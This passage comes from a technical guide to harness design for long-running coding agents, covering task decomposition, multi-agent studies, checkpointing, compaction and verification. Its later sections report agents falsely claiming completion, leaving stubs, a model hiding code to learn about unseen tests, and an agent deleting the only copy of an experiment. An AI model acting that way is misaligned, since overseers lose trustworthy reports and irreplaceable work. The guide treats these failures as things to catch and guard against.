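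When an advance plan is wrong, unit after unit needs the same correction. If the plan stores money as floating-point numbers, for example, every module repeats the mistake. Planning during the run tends to fail by covering too little of the job. In one of Cursor's designs, the planner handed out a few narrow tasks and declared the job complete.

A plan made in advance can also leave no time to react. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li et al., 2026) describes a run in which the coding agent Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild seqtk, a program for processing biological sequences. After 17.5 minutes, the main agent handed 22 commands to 20 subagents (workers it starts) in a single batch. It then waited for all of them, with a two-hour timeout. Only two reported back before the deadline. Five others had already written files, but the main agent was still waiting and never tested the combined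 program, which passed 92 of 440 tests.

In the same study, OpenAI's Codex typically started its first subagent 4% of the way into a run, before it had planned the rest, compared with 22% for Claude Code and 26% for Kimi Code. Claude Code and Kimi Code solved fewer tasks overall when they could use subagents, but Codex did not. This is weak evidence for planning along the way, because the three products use different models and coordinate their subagents differently.

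### Small units or large ones

Small units are easy to check and cheap to redo, but each one needs a brief, a handoff and a check. The earlier model of errors over many steps can be extended to show the trade-off. Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, a unit has m steps, and the check at the end catches every failure and sends the agent back to the start of the unit. If the brief, handoff and check together cost as much as c steps, the expected cost per finished step is

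(m + c) / (m × p^m)

With p = 0.99 and c = 10, this comes to 3.2 for units of 5 steps, 1.8 for units of 27 steps and 3.0 for units of 100. The best size is about 27. If the agent's reliability rises to 99.9% per step, the best size rises to about 95, so units sized for last year's model may well be too small for this year's. Real checks miss errors and real agents repair some of them midway, so the formula is useful only for showing whether to make units larger or smaller.

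A unit is probably too large if workers keep returning part of it as though it were the whole. It is too small if the agents spend more effort writing briefs and merging results than doing the work. Agents that divide the work themselves seem to make too many units more often than too few. Li and colleagues read all 1,062 of their runs with subagents and counted 804 coordination failures. In 154 of these, the main agent spread the work so widely that it used up the budget, while in only nine it gave a subagent too much work.

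### Where to cut

The company could divide the port by module (tax, discounts, printing), by feature (everything needed for a domestic invoice, then for a foreign one) or by stage (translate everything, get it to compile, then fix whatever fails the tests).

Dividing by module gives each worker its own files, which prevents most merge conflicts, but problems arise where the modules have to work together. In one of Lyu and colleagues' runs, the main agent wrote the core of an interpreter for the programming language Lua and gave each of the nine standard libraries to a subagent. The team's version failed 76 tests that a single agent's version passed, and 69 of these needed access to a part of the core that no agent had been told to provide. A team working by module may also seem to have made more progress than it has. Where the hidden tests examined modules separately, teams had passed 47%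 of them after five minutes, compared with 17% for a single agent. Where the tests ran the whole program, teams had no such lead, because nothing passed until an agent had written the file that joined the modules.

Dividing by feature produces something testable much sooner. After the first unit, the company can compare real domestic invoices with last year's. But features share code, so two workers may both need to change the tax module. Many merge conflicts, or lost work, suggest that too many features are being built at once. Li and colleagues counted 42 collisions in the same file and 120 cases in which one agent overwrote a finished result.

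Sumner divided the Bun port largely by stage. Every agent does one kind of work under one set of instructions, which makes the instructions easy to improve. However, errors from the first stage surface late, as his compiler errors did, and workers may sit idle until the previous stage ends. A common variant gives each stage to an agent with its own role, such as designer, programmer or tester. Cai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Designing LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems for Software Engineering Tasks*, reviewed 106 papers on such systems and found cooperation between roles to be the most common of 16 design patterns, though this doesn't show that it works better than the alternatives.

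### What decomposition added in OneDayAgent

Few experiments test the effect of dividing a task without also adding parallel agents. *OneDayAgent* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, August 2026) did so with a 2 by 2 ablation that switched decomposition and verification on and off separately. It used one model, GLM-5.2, on 104 everyday assignments, such as revising a slide deck from web research. With decomposition on, a planner splits the request into at most six subtasks, which the harness runs in order. Each subtask receives the answers and files from earlier ones but not their full histories. With verification on, an evaluator compares the final product with the original request and sends any defects for repair. Another model graded the results from 0 to 1.

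| Arrangement | Score | Minutes per task | Tool calls per task | Perfect scores | Zero scores | Tasks on which it beat the full version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.771 | 27.6 | 28.4 | 52 | 9 | 12 |
| Decomposition only | 0.804 | 38.1 | 45.7 | 54 | 3 | 13 |
| Verification only | 0.804 | 29.7 | 29.3 | 51 | 2 | 17 |
| Both | 0.821 | 53.6 | 51.6 | 58 | 5 | – |

Decomposition and verification each added 3.3 percentage points when used alone. Verification took about two extra minutes per task, while decomposition took more than ten and needed 60% more tool calls. Together they added 5.0 points, less than the 6.6-point sum of their separate gains, which suggests that they fix some of the same failures. Adding decomposition to verification gained another 1.7 points and took another 24 minutes per task.

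Chance probably accounts for some of these differences. The arrangement that had only verification sent about four of its 104 tasks to repair, yet it had seven fewer zero scores than the arrangement with neither component. Verification can change a result only through a repair, so at least three of the seven must have another cause, most likely variation between runs. Zheng and colleagues report one score per arrangement and no measure of this variation. A difference of 1.7 points could easily disappear in a second trial.

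The experiment also can't show how many subtasks are best. With both components on, tasks that the planner left whole took 21 minutes on average and those it split into five subtasks took 117, but the planner presumably split harder tasks into more subtasks. To separate the effect of splitting from that of difficulty, someone would have to run the same tasks with the number of subtasks fixed at one, three and five.

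### One agent or several

Comparisons of single agents with teams have become much better since late 2025. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using the same prompts, tools and total budget. In an independent team, the agents work separately and the harness combines their answers. A centralised team has a coordinator that assigns and checks the work. The agents in a decentralised team debate until they agree. A hybrid team has a coordinator, but its workers can also talk to each other. The changes below are relative to the single agent, so +81% in finance means a rise from 35% to 63% of tasks.

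| Kind of task | Single agent's success rate | Best change reported for a team | Worst change reported for a team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% (centralised) | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | +9% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks with many tools | 63% | +6% (decentralised) | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% (independent) | −19% (centralised) |
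| Repairs to existing software | 52% | −2% (hybrid) | −15% (independent) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −39% (hybrid) | −70% (independent) |

On average, teams did about as well as single agents (−0.3%). Teams did better at financial analysis because one agent could read the news while another read company filings, and neither needed the other's result. They did worse at Minecraft planning, where each action depends on the one before. A single agent made an item by looking up the recipe, placing the material and crafting. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that all of them could already see, and so used much of its budget on messages.

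Kim and colleagues also propose that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of the tasks. This threshold comes from a regression in which the benefit of more agents is proportional to 0.040 − 0.236s, where s is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The benefit reaches zero at s = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. The threshold is uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 term runs from −0.074 to 0.155, and the 0.236 term is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for there being only six sets of tasks. Debating agents also did slightly better than a single agent on office tasks, even though the single agent already succeeded on 63% of them. The trials were very small, averaging 4,800 tokens of reasoning, about a hundredth of what it takes to read the Python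 program once.

Two studies from autumn 2026 test tasks much more like the port. Lyu and colleagues drew 30 tasks at random from each of two collections in which an agent builds a complete program without seeing the tests that will grade it. Codex either worked alone or was allowed to start subagents. With GPT-5.6 Sol, allowing subagents raised the share of tests passed by 1.2 percentage points in one collection and 2.9 in the other, at 3.2 and 3.8 times the cost. Two newer models gained 1.5 and 4.7 points. A single agent did at least as well for the same money. Two identical runs on the same task differed by about 7 points on average, so a company that tries each arrangement once will learn very little about which is better.

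Subagents helped more on hard tasks. On sixteen of these, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 8.8 points from subagents at nearly four times the cost, compared with 6.7 points from the one added instruction. The average gain from subagents on these tasks fell to 6.0 and then 2.8 points over the next two generations, so Lyu and colleagues conclude that newer models need subagents less. But in their random sample, the median gain on the ten hard tasks rose from 2.0 to 5.6 to 8.4 points. Neither trend is reliable, because there were so few tasks and results varied so much between runs.

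Three hard tasks were also left to run for many hours. At equal cost, the team did clearly better than a single agent on only one of them, a program for displaying differences between files. The single agent had written all 7,728 lines of that program in one file, while the team had spread its code over 22 files. Telling a single agent to split the work by module recovered at most a quarter of the team's lead after four hours, so instructions alone don't explain the lead. On another task, the team ended 20 points behind the single agent.

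Li and colleagues ran Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code on 354 tasks with and without subagents, for a total of 2,124 runs. On small repairs, Claude Code solved 83% of tasks alone and 59% with subagents. On the largest tasks, which extend a program through a series of dependent changes, it solved two of 28 alone and six with subagents. Averaged over the three products, the effect of subagents on tests passed rose with program size, from −8.3 points in the collection with the smallest programs to +4.3 in the one with the largest. Nearly all of the −8.3 comes from Claude Code, so the trend depends heavily on one product. Runs with subagents took longer on average in 14 of 15 combinations of product and task collection, and used 1.4 to 3.3 times as many tokens.

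In these studies, teams gain most on large or hard jobs with parts that don't depend on each other, and the gain is expensive. But the main agent usually chose the division, so the results don't show whether a division by the company's own engineers would do better. They also cast doubt on Cursor's conclusion that only a few moments in a large task need the strongest model. When Lyu and colleagues gave a strong main agent cheaper subagents, it did worse than the same agent alone in both collections, and cost about 7% more in one and 70% more in the other. Kim and colleagues found that strong workers mattered more than a strong coordinator on web searches. Cursor's cheap workers did well on a database, perhaps partly because it had an unusually detailed manual.

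There is less evidence on how large a team should be. Kim and colleagues got the best results from seven agents with one older model, while a stronger model did best with fewer. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) puts the best number for building applications at about eight, but only because each agent used the fewest tokens at that size. Total token use kept rising, and low use per agent doesn't mean the application was good.

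### A procedure for choosing the size of a unit

1. Start with the check. A unit should end in something that a test or comparison can judge, such as a set of invoices. This rests on practitioners' reports, chiefly Osmani's advice on done-conditions and Sumner's use of Bun's tests.
2. Give one agent a sample of the work before dividing the rest. This also comes from practice, such as Sumner's trial on three files, though the variation that Lyu and colleagues measured is a reason to repeat the sample a few times.
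3. If the agent stops too early, strengthen the checking before making the units smaller. Two comparisons support this: verification matched decomposition in OneDayAgent at much lower cost, and one instruction gave GPT-5.6 Sol most of the average gain from subagents.
4. Keep steps that depend on each other in one unit, and separate work that doesn't. This rests on Kim and colleagues' comparison, but their tasks were far shorter than a long run.
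5. Give every file one owner, and make someone responsible for joining the parts. The failures in Li and colleagues' logs and the Lua run point this way, although neither study tested the remedy.
6. Set aside time for joining and testing, and don't make the whole run wait for its slowest unit. The seqtk run and Cursor's early designs both failed here, so this rests on individual cases.
7. After the first few units, adjust the size. Enlarge the units if briefs and merging take up most of the effort, and shrink them if workers return incomplete work. This is practitioners' trial and error, with some support from the formula above.

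For the port, this would probably mean that one agent handles money and rounding first, then a complete domestic invoice. Several agents would take on the remaining modules only after those invoices match, and each agent would have its own files.

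## Saving progress and handing it to the next session

Suppose an agent has finished the code for money and rounding and is halfway through the first domestic invoice when its machine crashes. Its Go files were in the sandbox, the isolated environment (often a container) where the agent runs commands and edits files. The harness held the history of its requests and their results. If the sandbox and harness both ran on the crashed machine, and the files and history had not been copied elsewhere, the next session starts from scratch.

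When a session ends normally, the files remain, but the next session doesn't get the full history. The new agent can read the Go code, but it can't see that the previous agent first stored prices in whole cents, found that a unit price of $0.0125 lost its last two digits, and switched to ten-thousandths of a dollar. The new agent may well change the code back to cents to simplify it.

A workflow can keep several kinds of record, and each of them misses something:

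| Record | What it keeps | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Version control, usually Git | Every committed version of the files, with a short message for each | Uncommitted changes, running programs and most of the reasoning |
| Progress file | What the agent did, what failed and what comes next | Anything the agent forgot or misjudged |
| Feature list | Which of the required results exist so far | How to produce the missing ones |
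| Append-only event log | Every model response, tool request and tool result in order, with no later changes | A copy of the files; it also soon grows too long for the model to read whole |
| Compaction summary | The main points of the session so far | Details that seemed unimportant when the model wrote the summary |

Git helps after a crash only if the agent also pushes its commits to a repository on another machine. For scientific computing projects that last for days, Anthropic advises agents to commit and push after every meaningful piece of work, which also lets a person follow the run remotely.

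### Anthropic's first harness for long runs

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) described a way to combine the first three records. The example task was to build a copy of claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website, from a one-line request. Even with compaction, Claude Opus 4.5 failed in two ways. It tried to build the whole site at once and ran out of context partway through a feature, so the next session had to guess what had happened. Later in the project, a new session would see that many features worked and declare the job done.

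Anthropic dealt with both problems by giving the first session a different job from the rest. This initialising session builds no features. It prepares the project as follows:

1. It expands the request into a list of more than 200 features, such as a user opening a new chat, typing a question and seeing an answer. Each feature comes with steps for testing it and starts out marked as failing.
2. It writes a script that starts the application, so that later sessions don't have to work out how.
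3. It creates a progress file and makes the first Git commit.

Every later session is a coding session, which starts with an empty context and follows the same routine:

1. Check which folder it is working in.
2. Read the progress file and the recent commits.
3. Read the feature list and pick the most important feature that still fails.
4. Start the application and test something basic, such as sending a message and getting a reply. If that doesn't work, repair it before adding anything.
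5. Build the chosen feature and nothing else.
6. Test the feature in a browser, as a user would, and only then mark it as passing.
7. Commit the code with a descriptive message and add a summary to the progress file.

The feature list is meant to keep the agent from declaring the project finished too early, since an agent that sees 140 features still marked as failing is unlikely to conclude that the work is done. Working on one feature at a time makes the agent less likely to run out of context partway through a feature. The basic test at the start catches damage that the agent didn't mention in the previous session. Each session should also end in what Anthropic calls a "clean state", with code that is orderly, documented, free of major bugs and ready for a developer to build on. If a change turns out badly, the agent can use Git to return to the last working version.

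The initialising agent and the coding agent use the same model, tools and system prompt, and differ only in their first user message, so a team can copy the arrangement with two prompts and a loop. Anthropic chose JSON, a structured data format, for the feature list because the model was less likely to rewrite it improperly than a plain text file. The prompt also forbids the agent to change anything in the list except the pass mark. But this is only an instruction, and an agent can still end its work early by marking a broken feature as passing.

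For the port, each entry in the list could be a kind of invoice, such as "domestic, two tax rates, percentage surcharge", with the stored invoices that the Go program must reproduce. The company could also go further than Anthropic and let only the comparison script change whether an entry is marked as passing.

The content of the progress file matters more than its format. Anthropic suggests recording the current status, finished tasks, failed approaches and why each failed, accuracy figures at important stages, and known limitations. It considers the failed approaches the most important, because later sessions will otherwise try them again. In its example, from a physics program, the agent noted that one equation solver didn't work for a particular system and that it had switched to another. A useful note for the port would be just as specific: "Tried whole cents for prices. Unit prices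 such as $0.0125 lose digits. Using ten-thousandths; don't change back."

The evidence for this harness is its makers' account of what worked for them. Anthropic doesn't report how many runs it made, how often they succeeded, or what happens when it removes only the feature list. It says it tuned the design for web applications and didn't know whether several specialised agents would do better. Some details are already out of date, since Claude Code now saves relevant notes automatically, according to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026).

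### Compaction or a context reset

Anthropic's November harness started every coding session with an empty context. A later Anthropic post says this was important because Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model in that harness, tended to wrap up its work prematurely as it neared its own estimate of its context limit. Anthropic calls this "context anxiety". In the port, an agent with a nearly full context window might write placeholders for the last two modules and report that the program is complete.

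Anthropic found that agents could still wrap up their work too early after compaction. A context reset fixed this because the new session had a whole context window available. But resets make the harness more complicated, each new session uses time and tokens to work out where the task stands, and the handoff has to contain everything the next agent needs.

With Opus 4.5, Anthropic dropped the resets and ran its agents in one continuous session for the whole build, using automatic compaction to manage the growing history. Its post on harness design says that Opus 4.5 "largely removed" the behaviour, while *Scaling Managed Agents* says that the behaviour was gone and the resets were no longer useful.

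This is consistent with the November finding that Opus 4.5 with compaction couldn't build a good web application from a one-line prompt. The later harness still had a planner that wrote a full specification, a generator that built one feature at a time, and an evaluator that tested the result. The lack of this structure may have been the main problem in November, and the lack of resets a much smaller one. Anthropic hasn't published a comparison that separates the two effects.

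Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, its current guide for developers, also leaves open whether to compact the history or start a new context window. It still warns that Claude may try to wrap up its work near the context limit, and it recommends telling the model that the harness will compact the history and that it shouldn't stop early. This takes one paragraph in a prompt, so it is worth trying before building resets into a harness. But the guide also suggests considering a new window instead of compaction, because the latest models are very good at working out the state of a project from its files.

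A team can check its own logs for context anxiety. If agents wrongly report that a task is finished much more often when the context window is nearly full than when it is half full, the model probably has the problem. The team should repeat this check when it changes models.

Repeated compaction has another weakness, which a new model may reduce but won't necessarily remove. Each summary is based partly on the previous one, so a detail has to survive every round. If a detail has a 95% chance of surviving each compaction, its chance of surviving twenty is 36% (0.95^20). A sentence in a file isn't re-summarised each time, so it remains available as long as agents don't change or delete it and later sessions read the file. The agent should therefore write each decision to a file as soon as it is made, whichever method the harness uses.

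For the port, a reasonable compromise would be to compact the context within a unit and reset it between units. An agent halfway through tracing a wrong total has a lot in its context that it hasn't written down, and a reset would lose most of that. Once the unit is finished and its invoices match, the next agent can get nearly everything it needs from the code, the feature list and the progress file. This is an inference from how the two methods work and would need testing.

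### What a controlled comparison found

Compaction has much better evidence than context resets. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a harness in which they could change one component and keep the rest of the loop the same. They ran it with four open-weight models: Nvidia's Nemotron-3 in three sizes (30, 120 and 550 billion parameters) and Mistral-Medium-3.5. They tested it on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and requests from software projects, and Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks.

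The first experiment compared five ways of handling the history:

- No management. The run ends with an error when the history outgrows the window.
- Elision. The harness replaces old tool results, such as long file listings, with short placeholders.
- Elision with recall. The harness also stores the removed results, and the model can ask for them back.
- Summarisation. The model summarises older parts of the history.
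- A staged combination. The harness elides old results when the history reaches 60% of the usable window and summarises only if it still exceeds 85%. The model can recall what the harness removed.

All five leave the task description in place, and the four that shorten the history also keep at least the two most recent turns intact. Fan and colleagues tried each with windows of 32,000, 64,000, 96,000 and 128,000 tokens. Adding one test of planning and one of tools gives 22 settings for each model on each benchmark, or 176 in total.

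The table averages the results over the four models. The "managed" column is also an average over the four methods that shorten the history.

| Context window (tokens) | SWE-Bench Verified, unmanaged | SWE-Bench Verified, managed | Gain in points, SWE-Bench Verified | Gain in points, Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 10% | 46% | 35.7 | 9.5 |
| 64,000 | 34% | 50% | 15.9 | 7.5 |
| 96,000 | 45% | 51% | 5.5 | 4.8 |
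| 128,000 | 48% | 51% | 2.7 | 2.8 |

Most of the gain came from preventing runs from overflowing the context window. Without management, 79% of the SWE-Bench runs overflowed at the smallest window size, many of them while the agent was still looking for the relevant code, and 9% overflowed at 128,000 tokens. None of the managed runs overflowed at any size. Fan and colleagues classified what the agents did on each turn and found that management let them continue for longer but hardly changed how they worked.

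With management, expanding the window from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens raised success by only about five points, and nearly all of that came with the first doubling. At the largest window, management raised success by an average of 2.7 points, but the gain varied widely between models. Nemotron-3 550B gained about six points, while the smallest Nemotron and Mistral gained almost nothing.

The four management methods had similar success rates, so cost is the main reason to choose one over another. The staged combination was the cheapest on average at every window size. Elision costs almost nothing, and doing it early meant the harness needed fewer summaries, each of which requires another model call.

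Being able to recover removed material made no difference to success. Elision with recall did better than plain elision in 15 of 32 comparisons, worse in 14 and equally well in three. In more than half of the settings that offered recall, the models never used it. The smallest Nemotron on Terminal-Bench used it most, about four times per task at the smallest window, and scored 3.4 points lower than with plain elision. A harness designer therefore shouldn't assume that a deleted detail is safe because the agent could look it up, since the agent first has to realise that something is missing.

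The planning test is also relevant to progress files and feature lists. The harness asked the model for a plan at the start, kept it outside the history, and added the current version to the model's input on every turn. On SWE-Bench Verified, this raised the smallest model's success rate from 13.6% to 25.2%, and the share of its runs that ended before it had edited any file fell from 69% to 28%. The middle-sized Nemotron did not improve consistently. For Nemotron-3 550B and Mistral, planning cut the cost on SWE-Bench Verified by about 30% and 32%, while success rates fell by 2.0 and 0.4 percentage points, differences small enough to be due to chance.

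Most of those savings came from checking less after an edit. Fan and colleagues regard the omitted checks as largely redundant, which seems true for these tasks. A company worried about false passes may not want to save money by skipping them.

The last test replaced the separate tools for reading, searching and editing files with a plain command line. The smallest model's success rate on SWE-Bench Verified fell to 10.2%, while Nemotron-3 550B did slightly better at less than half the cost. Mistral's rate fell from 68.6% to 45.4%, but it gained 6.7 points on Terminal-Bench, where it already worked mostly through the command line. So the same change to a harness can improve one model's results and greatly worsen those of another with similar general ability.

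Fan and colleagues' results are limited evidence about long runs, and they can't show what happens to a project after its twentieth compaction. Every task stopped after 300 steps at most, there were no human reviewers, and the models were open-weight ones, not the strongest commercial models. Most importantly for the choice between compaction and resets, the experiment didn't include resets. Typical SWE-Bench runs were also short enough to fit in the 128,000-token window. The port would outgrow even a one-million-token window, so it is closer to the 32,000-token condition, where some form of context management was essential.

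### Keeping the log apart from the machines

Anthropic's November design preserves a run's progress when a session ends, but a crash can still destroy anything stored only on the machine that crashes. Anthropic had this problem with Managed Agents, its service for running long tasks for customers. The first version kept the log, the harness and the sandbox in one container. If the container failed, the whole session was lost. If it stopped responding, engineers couldn't tell from outside whether the harness had a bug, the connection had dropped messages or the container had gone offline. To find out, they would have had to open the container, which often held customers' data.

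Anthropic then separated the three parts. The log, which it calls the session, now has its own durable storage. The harness only runs the loop and writes each event to the log as it happens. It now calls the sandbox like any other tool, by sending a command and getting text back.

If the sandbox crashes, the harness passes the error to the model as the result of the failed command. If the model retries, the harness sets up a new sandbox from a standard recipe. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and resumes after the last recorded event. The log therefore has to survive, while the service can replace the sandbox and the harness.

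Software engineers call the general technique durable execution. A program records the result of each completed step outside itself, and after a crash a new copy uses the recorded results instead of repeating the steps. If the program uses a language model, the recorded results have to include the model's responses. If a new copy of the harness queried the model again about how to store amounts of money, it might get a different answer from the one the existing code depends on.

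The log doesn't replace version control. The recipe for a new sandbox restores the starting conditions, such as a copy of the project's repository. Any Go code the agent hadn't pushed from the old sandbox would be missing, although the log would record that the agent had written it. The resumed agent should compare the log with the files before it continues, much as the November harness tests the application at the start of every session.

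A complete log also helps with compaction. Anthropic argues that summarising and trimming are risky because nobody can tell in advance which details a later step will need. In Managed Agents, the original events stay in the log, and the harness can fetch any stretch of them. Fan and colleagues' results suggest that models may rarely retrieve this material, but the study used weaker models and shorter tasks. Even if models never retrieved anything from the log, it would still be necessary for recovery.

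Separating the parts also improves security, because Anthropic can keep passwords and access tokens out of the sandbox where the agent's code runs. The only measured benefit Anthropic reports is speed. The median wait for the first output fell by about 60% because sandboxes now start only when a session needs one. Anthropic gives no figures on how often sessions failed before or after the change.

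### What resuming can't undo

Rolling back to a saved state restores files, but it doesn't recall an email or return a payment. The specification for the port avoids this problem by including an instruction to skip anything that would email or charge a customer. Suppose the company later has an agent send reminders for 600 overdue invoices overnight, and the harness crashes at number 213. The log contains the request to send that reminder but no result. The harness may have crashed before the email went out, or after it went out but before recording the result. The customer may get the reminder twice if the new harness sends it again, or never get it if the new harness skips it.

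Saving more often doesn't help, because there is always a moment between the action and the record of it. There are several ways to deal with this:

- Give each action a fixed identifier. Before sending, the harness writes to the log that it is about to send, say, "October reminder, invoice 213". It includes the same identifier in the request. Many payment services recognise an identifier they have seen before and return the earlier result without charging again.
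- Look before repeating. If the service doesn't support identifiers, the resumed harness can search the sent messages or the list of payments. If it still can't tell, it should leave the case to a person.
- Separate preparing from releasing. The agent puts reminders or payments in a queue, and a person or a simple program releases each one once.

The harness should create the identifier, not the model. After a restart, the model may word its request differently and generate a new identifier, so the service would treat the second payment as a separate one. An identifier built from the invoice number and the month will be the same every time.

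The record of completed actions should be kept outside the project's repository. Otherwise, rolling the project back from Tuesday to Monday also erases the list of emails sent on Tuesday, and the agent sends them again. A context reset can cause the same duplication if the handoff doesn't mention the emails, so every new session should read the record before doing anything that affects the outside world.

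Automatic retries need similar care. In Managed Agents, the model receives an error when a command fails and may run the command again. Rerunning tests is harmless, but a sandbox can also fail just after sending a payment. The error looks the same, so a retry could send the payment twice.

If an agent must never make payments, Anthropic recommends giving it a tool that can request or queue them, but no tool that can move money. Anthropic also provides instructions that forbid the agent to send payments, but warns that they guide the model and don't enforce the ban. If an agent is meant to make payments, Anthropic advises having a person approve each call. For other actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting files or posting to shared systems, it suggests telling the agent to ask first. Nobody will answer during an unattended run, so the agent should queue the action and continue with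 other work.

### How often to save

Saving too rarely wastes work after a crash, and saving too often wastes time on the saves. A formula that the computer scientist John Young published in 1974 balances the two. Let C be the time one save takes, M the average time between failures, and T the interval between saves. Saving then takes up about C/T of the working time. A crash comes, on average, halfway through an interval and destroys T/2 of work, so crashes cost about T/(2M) of the working time. The total is

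C/T + T/(2M)

and it is smallest when the two parts are equal, which gives

T = √(2 × C × M)

If saving takes 5 minutes and the machine fails every 10 hours on average, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 5 × 600), or about 77 minutes. Saves and lost work then take up about 13% of the time. A rough guess at the failure rate is good enough, because saving every 40 or 150 minutes instead raises the total only to about 16%.

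Saving a state could plausibly take five minutes if the company tests it by building the program and running last year's invoices through it, but a Git commit is much faster. If a commit and push take ten seconds, the same formula gives an interval of 14 minutes. Writing an event to a log takes almost no time, so the harness can do it at every step. The company could combine these by logging every step, committing about every quarter of an hour, and saving a tested state at the end of whichever unit finishes closest to the 77-minute mark.

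If four sandboxes each fail every 10 hours, one of them will fail about every two and a half hours. If each failure sends all four agents back to a common saved state, the best interval between saves falls from 77 minutes to 39. Agents that can each resume on their own can keep the 77-minute interval.

Young's formula assumes that failures come at random, that restarting takes no time, and that T is short compared with M. It also assumes that every failure is noticed at once. That is true of a crash, because the harness stops or receives an error, but not of an agent that has drifted from its task or made a wrong decision, because it keeps working and saving.

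Suppose the agent introduces the rounding mistake two hours into the port and somebody notices it nine hours in. With a save every 77 minutes, there are seven saved states, and only the first is free of the mistake. Going back to it loses seven hours and 43 minutes of work. Saving twice as often would have reduced this loss by about 40 minutes, while noticing the mistake three hours into the port would have reduced it by six hours. More frequent saving therefore does little to reduce the work lost to drift, which depends much more on the checks and on how often a person reviews the work.

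Old saved states are still useful here, because a harness that keeps only the latest three would have no clean one left. Once somebody has an invoice that reveals the mistake, they can find the last clean state quickly. They test the middle one of the seven, discard the half that can't contain the answer, and repeat, which takes at most three tests. The new session should then start with a context reset and a corrected handoff. Resuming from the old log would put the same history back in the model's context, including its earlier conclusion that Python and Go round the same way.

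## Checking the work and deciding when it is finished

The company can restore a clean saved state only if something reveals the mistake. The agent may not do so, because agents often report success on work that is wrong or incomplete.

### How wrong results get accepted

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations with eight families of models. In 45% of the failed airline tasks and 47% of the failed retail tasks, the agent claimed to have done something, such as issuing a refund, when the database showed otherwise. A second test covered 1,879 failed runs in which coding agents had recorded either success or failure in a separate field. The agents had recorded success in 76% of these runs. They used older models such as GPT-4o, so the figure may not hold for current models.

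In the port, a wrong result could get through in at least four ways:

- The agent claims completion too early. It finishes tax and discounts, forgets credit notes and reports that the port is done.
- It leaves a stub, which is code that has the right name but doesn't do the job. In a music program that Anthropic had its agents build, the record button switched on and off without capturing any sound.
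- It tests superficially. One domestic invoice has the right total, so the agent marks all domestic invoices as passing.
- It satisfies the test but not the purpose. The Go program looks up each stored invoice by its number and prints the total it finds there. Every invoice from last year matches, but the program can't calculate next month's.

GPT-5.6 Sol did something similar to the last of these in METR's June tests. In one task, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about tests it was supposed to pass without seeing. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours depending on how it scored such attempts, so the scoring rule alone can change the result by a factor of 24. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest estimate puts the model roughly level with the older Claude Opus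 4.6, while the highest equals nearly seven working weeks. Excluding the attempts can also affect the estimate, because it left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

METR believes the wording of prompts and task instructions also affects how often a model cheats. The company should therefore write in the specification that the Go program must calculate every amount from the order data. It should also keep some of last year's invoices where the agent can't read them, as Cursor did with its database tests.

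An agent can also do damage on the way to a correct result. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran out of disk space and deleted the largest folder it could find. The folder held the only copy of a long-running experiment, yet the run passed its test. The final check on the port should confirm that the Python code, the stored invoices and the comparison script are unchanged.

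### What each kind of check can see

Automatic tests are easy to repeat, and an agent's confident report can't change their results. But they only cover the cases that somebody included. If the rounding mistake affects one invoice in 500, a random sample of 200 invoices has a 33% chance of containing an affected one (1 − 0.998^200). The company would need about 1,500 invoices for a 95% chance. It could instead write a single test invoice with an amount of exactly 2.5 cents, which Python and Go round differently.

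Self-review takes little effort but is unreliable. Anthropic found that agents tend to praise their own work even when a person can see it is mediocre. Rahman and colleagues studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science, in which human annotators had marked the first mistake. After that mistake, the agent solved the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% it never noticed the mistake.

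Whether agents recovered from mistakes depended heavily on feedback from their environment. Software agents often failed to notice their own mistakes but recovered anyway, because error messages and test results revealed the errors. Agents operating a computer were more likely to notice a mistake but stayed stuck without that kind of feedback. An agent will therefore probably benefit more from a test it can run than from an instruction to recheck its work.

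A separate evaluator starts without the history that led the worker to its conclusion. In OneDayAgent, adding one raised the average score by 3.3 points. However, an evaluator that reads only the worker's account can be misled by it. Advani tested whether five models acting as judges, with five different prompts, could tell false claims of success from real successes. The score was the chance that a judge would rate a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5. No judge scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification. Confident closing messages made the judges more likely to believe the agent had completed the task.

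A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. But it had learned from labelled examples in the same benchmark, and a company starting a new kind of run won't have labelled examples. The judges also had no access to the database. In telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check whether the repair had worked, false claims made up only 3% of failures. Advani is cautious about the cause because this was the only setting of its kind. Still, the result fits the other evidence that an evaluator needs to inspect the product itself. For the port, the evaluator should run the Go program, compare invoices, and treat the worker's handoff as a list of claims to test.

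### Checking after every unit or once at the end

In the earlier model of accumulating errors, a run of 100 steps with a 99% chance of success at each step ends correctly 37% of the time. Suppose a check after every ten steps catches 90% of wrong blocks, and the agent redoes each rejected block from the last saved state. Each attempt at a ten-step block has a 0.99^10, or 90.4%, chance of being correct and a 9.6% chance of being wrong.

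On any one attempt, the check accepts a correct block with probability 0.904 and a wrong one with probability 0.0096. The share of accepted blocks that are correct is therefore

0.904 / (0.904 + 0.0096) = 98.95%

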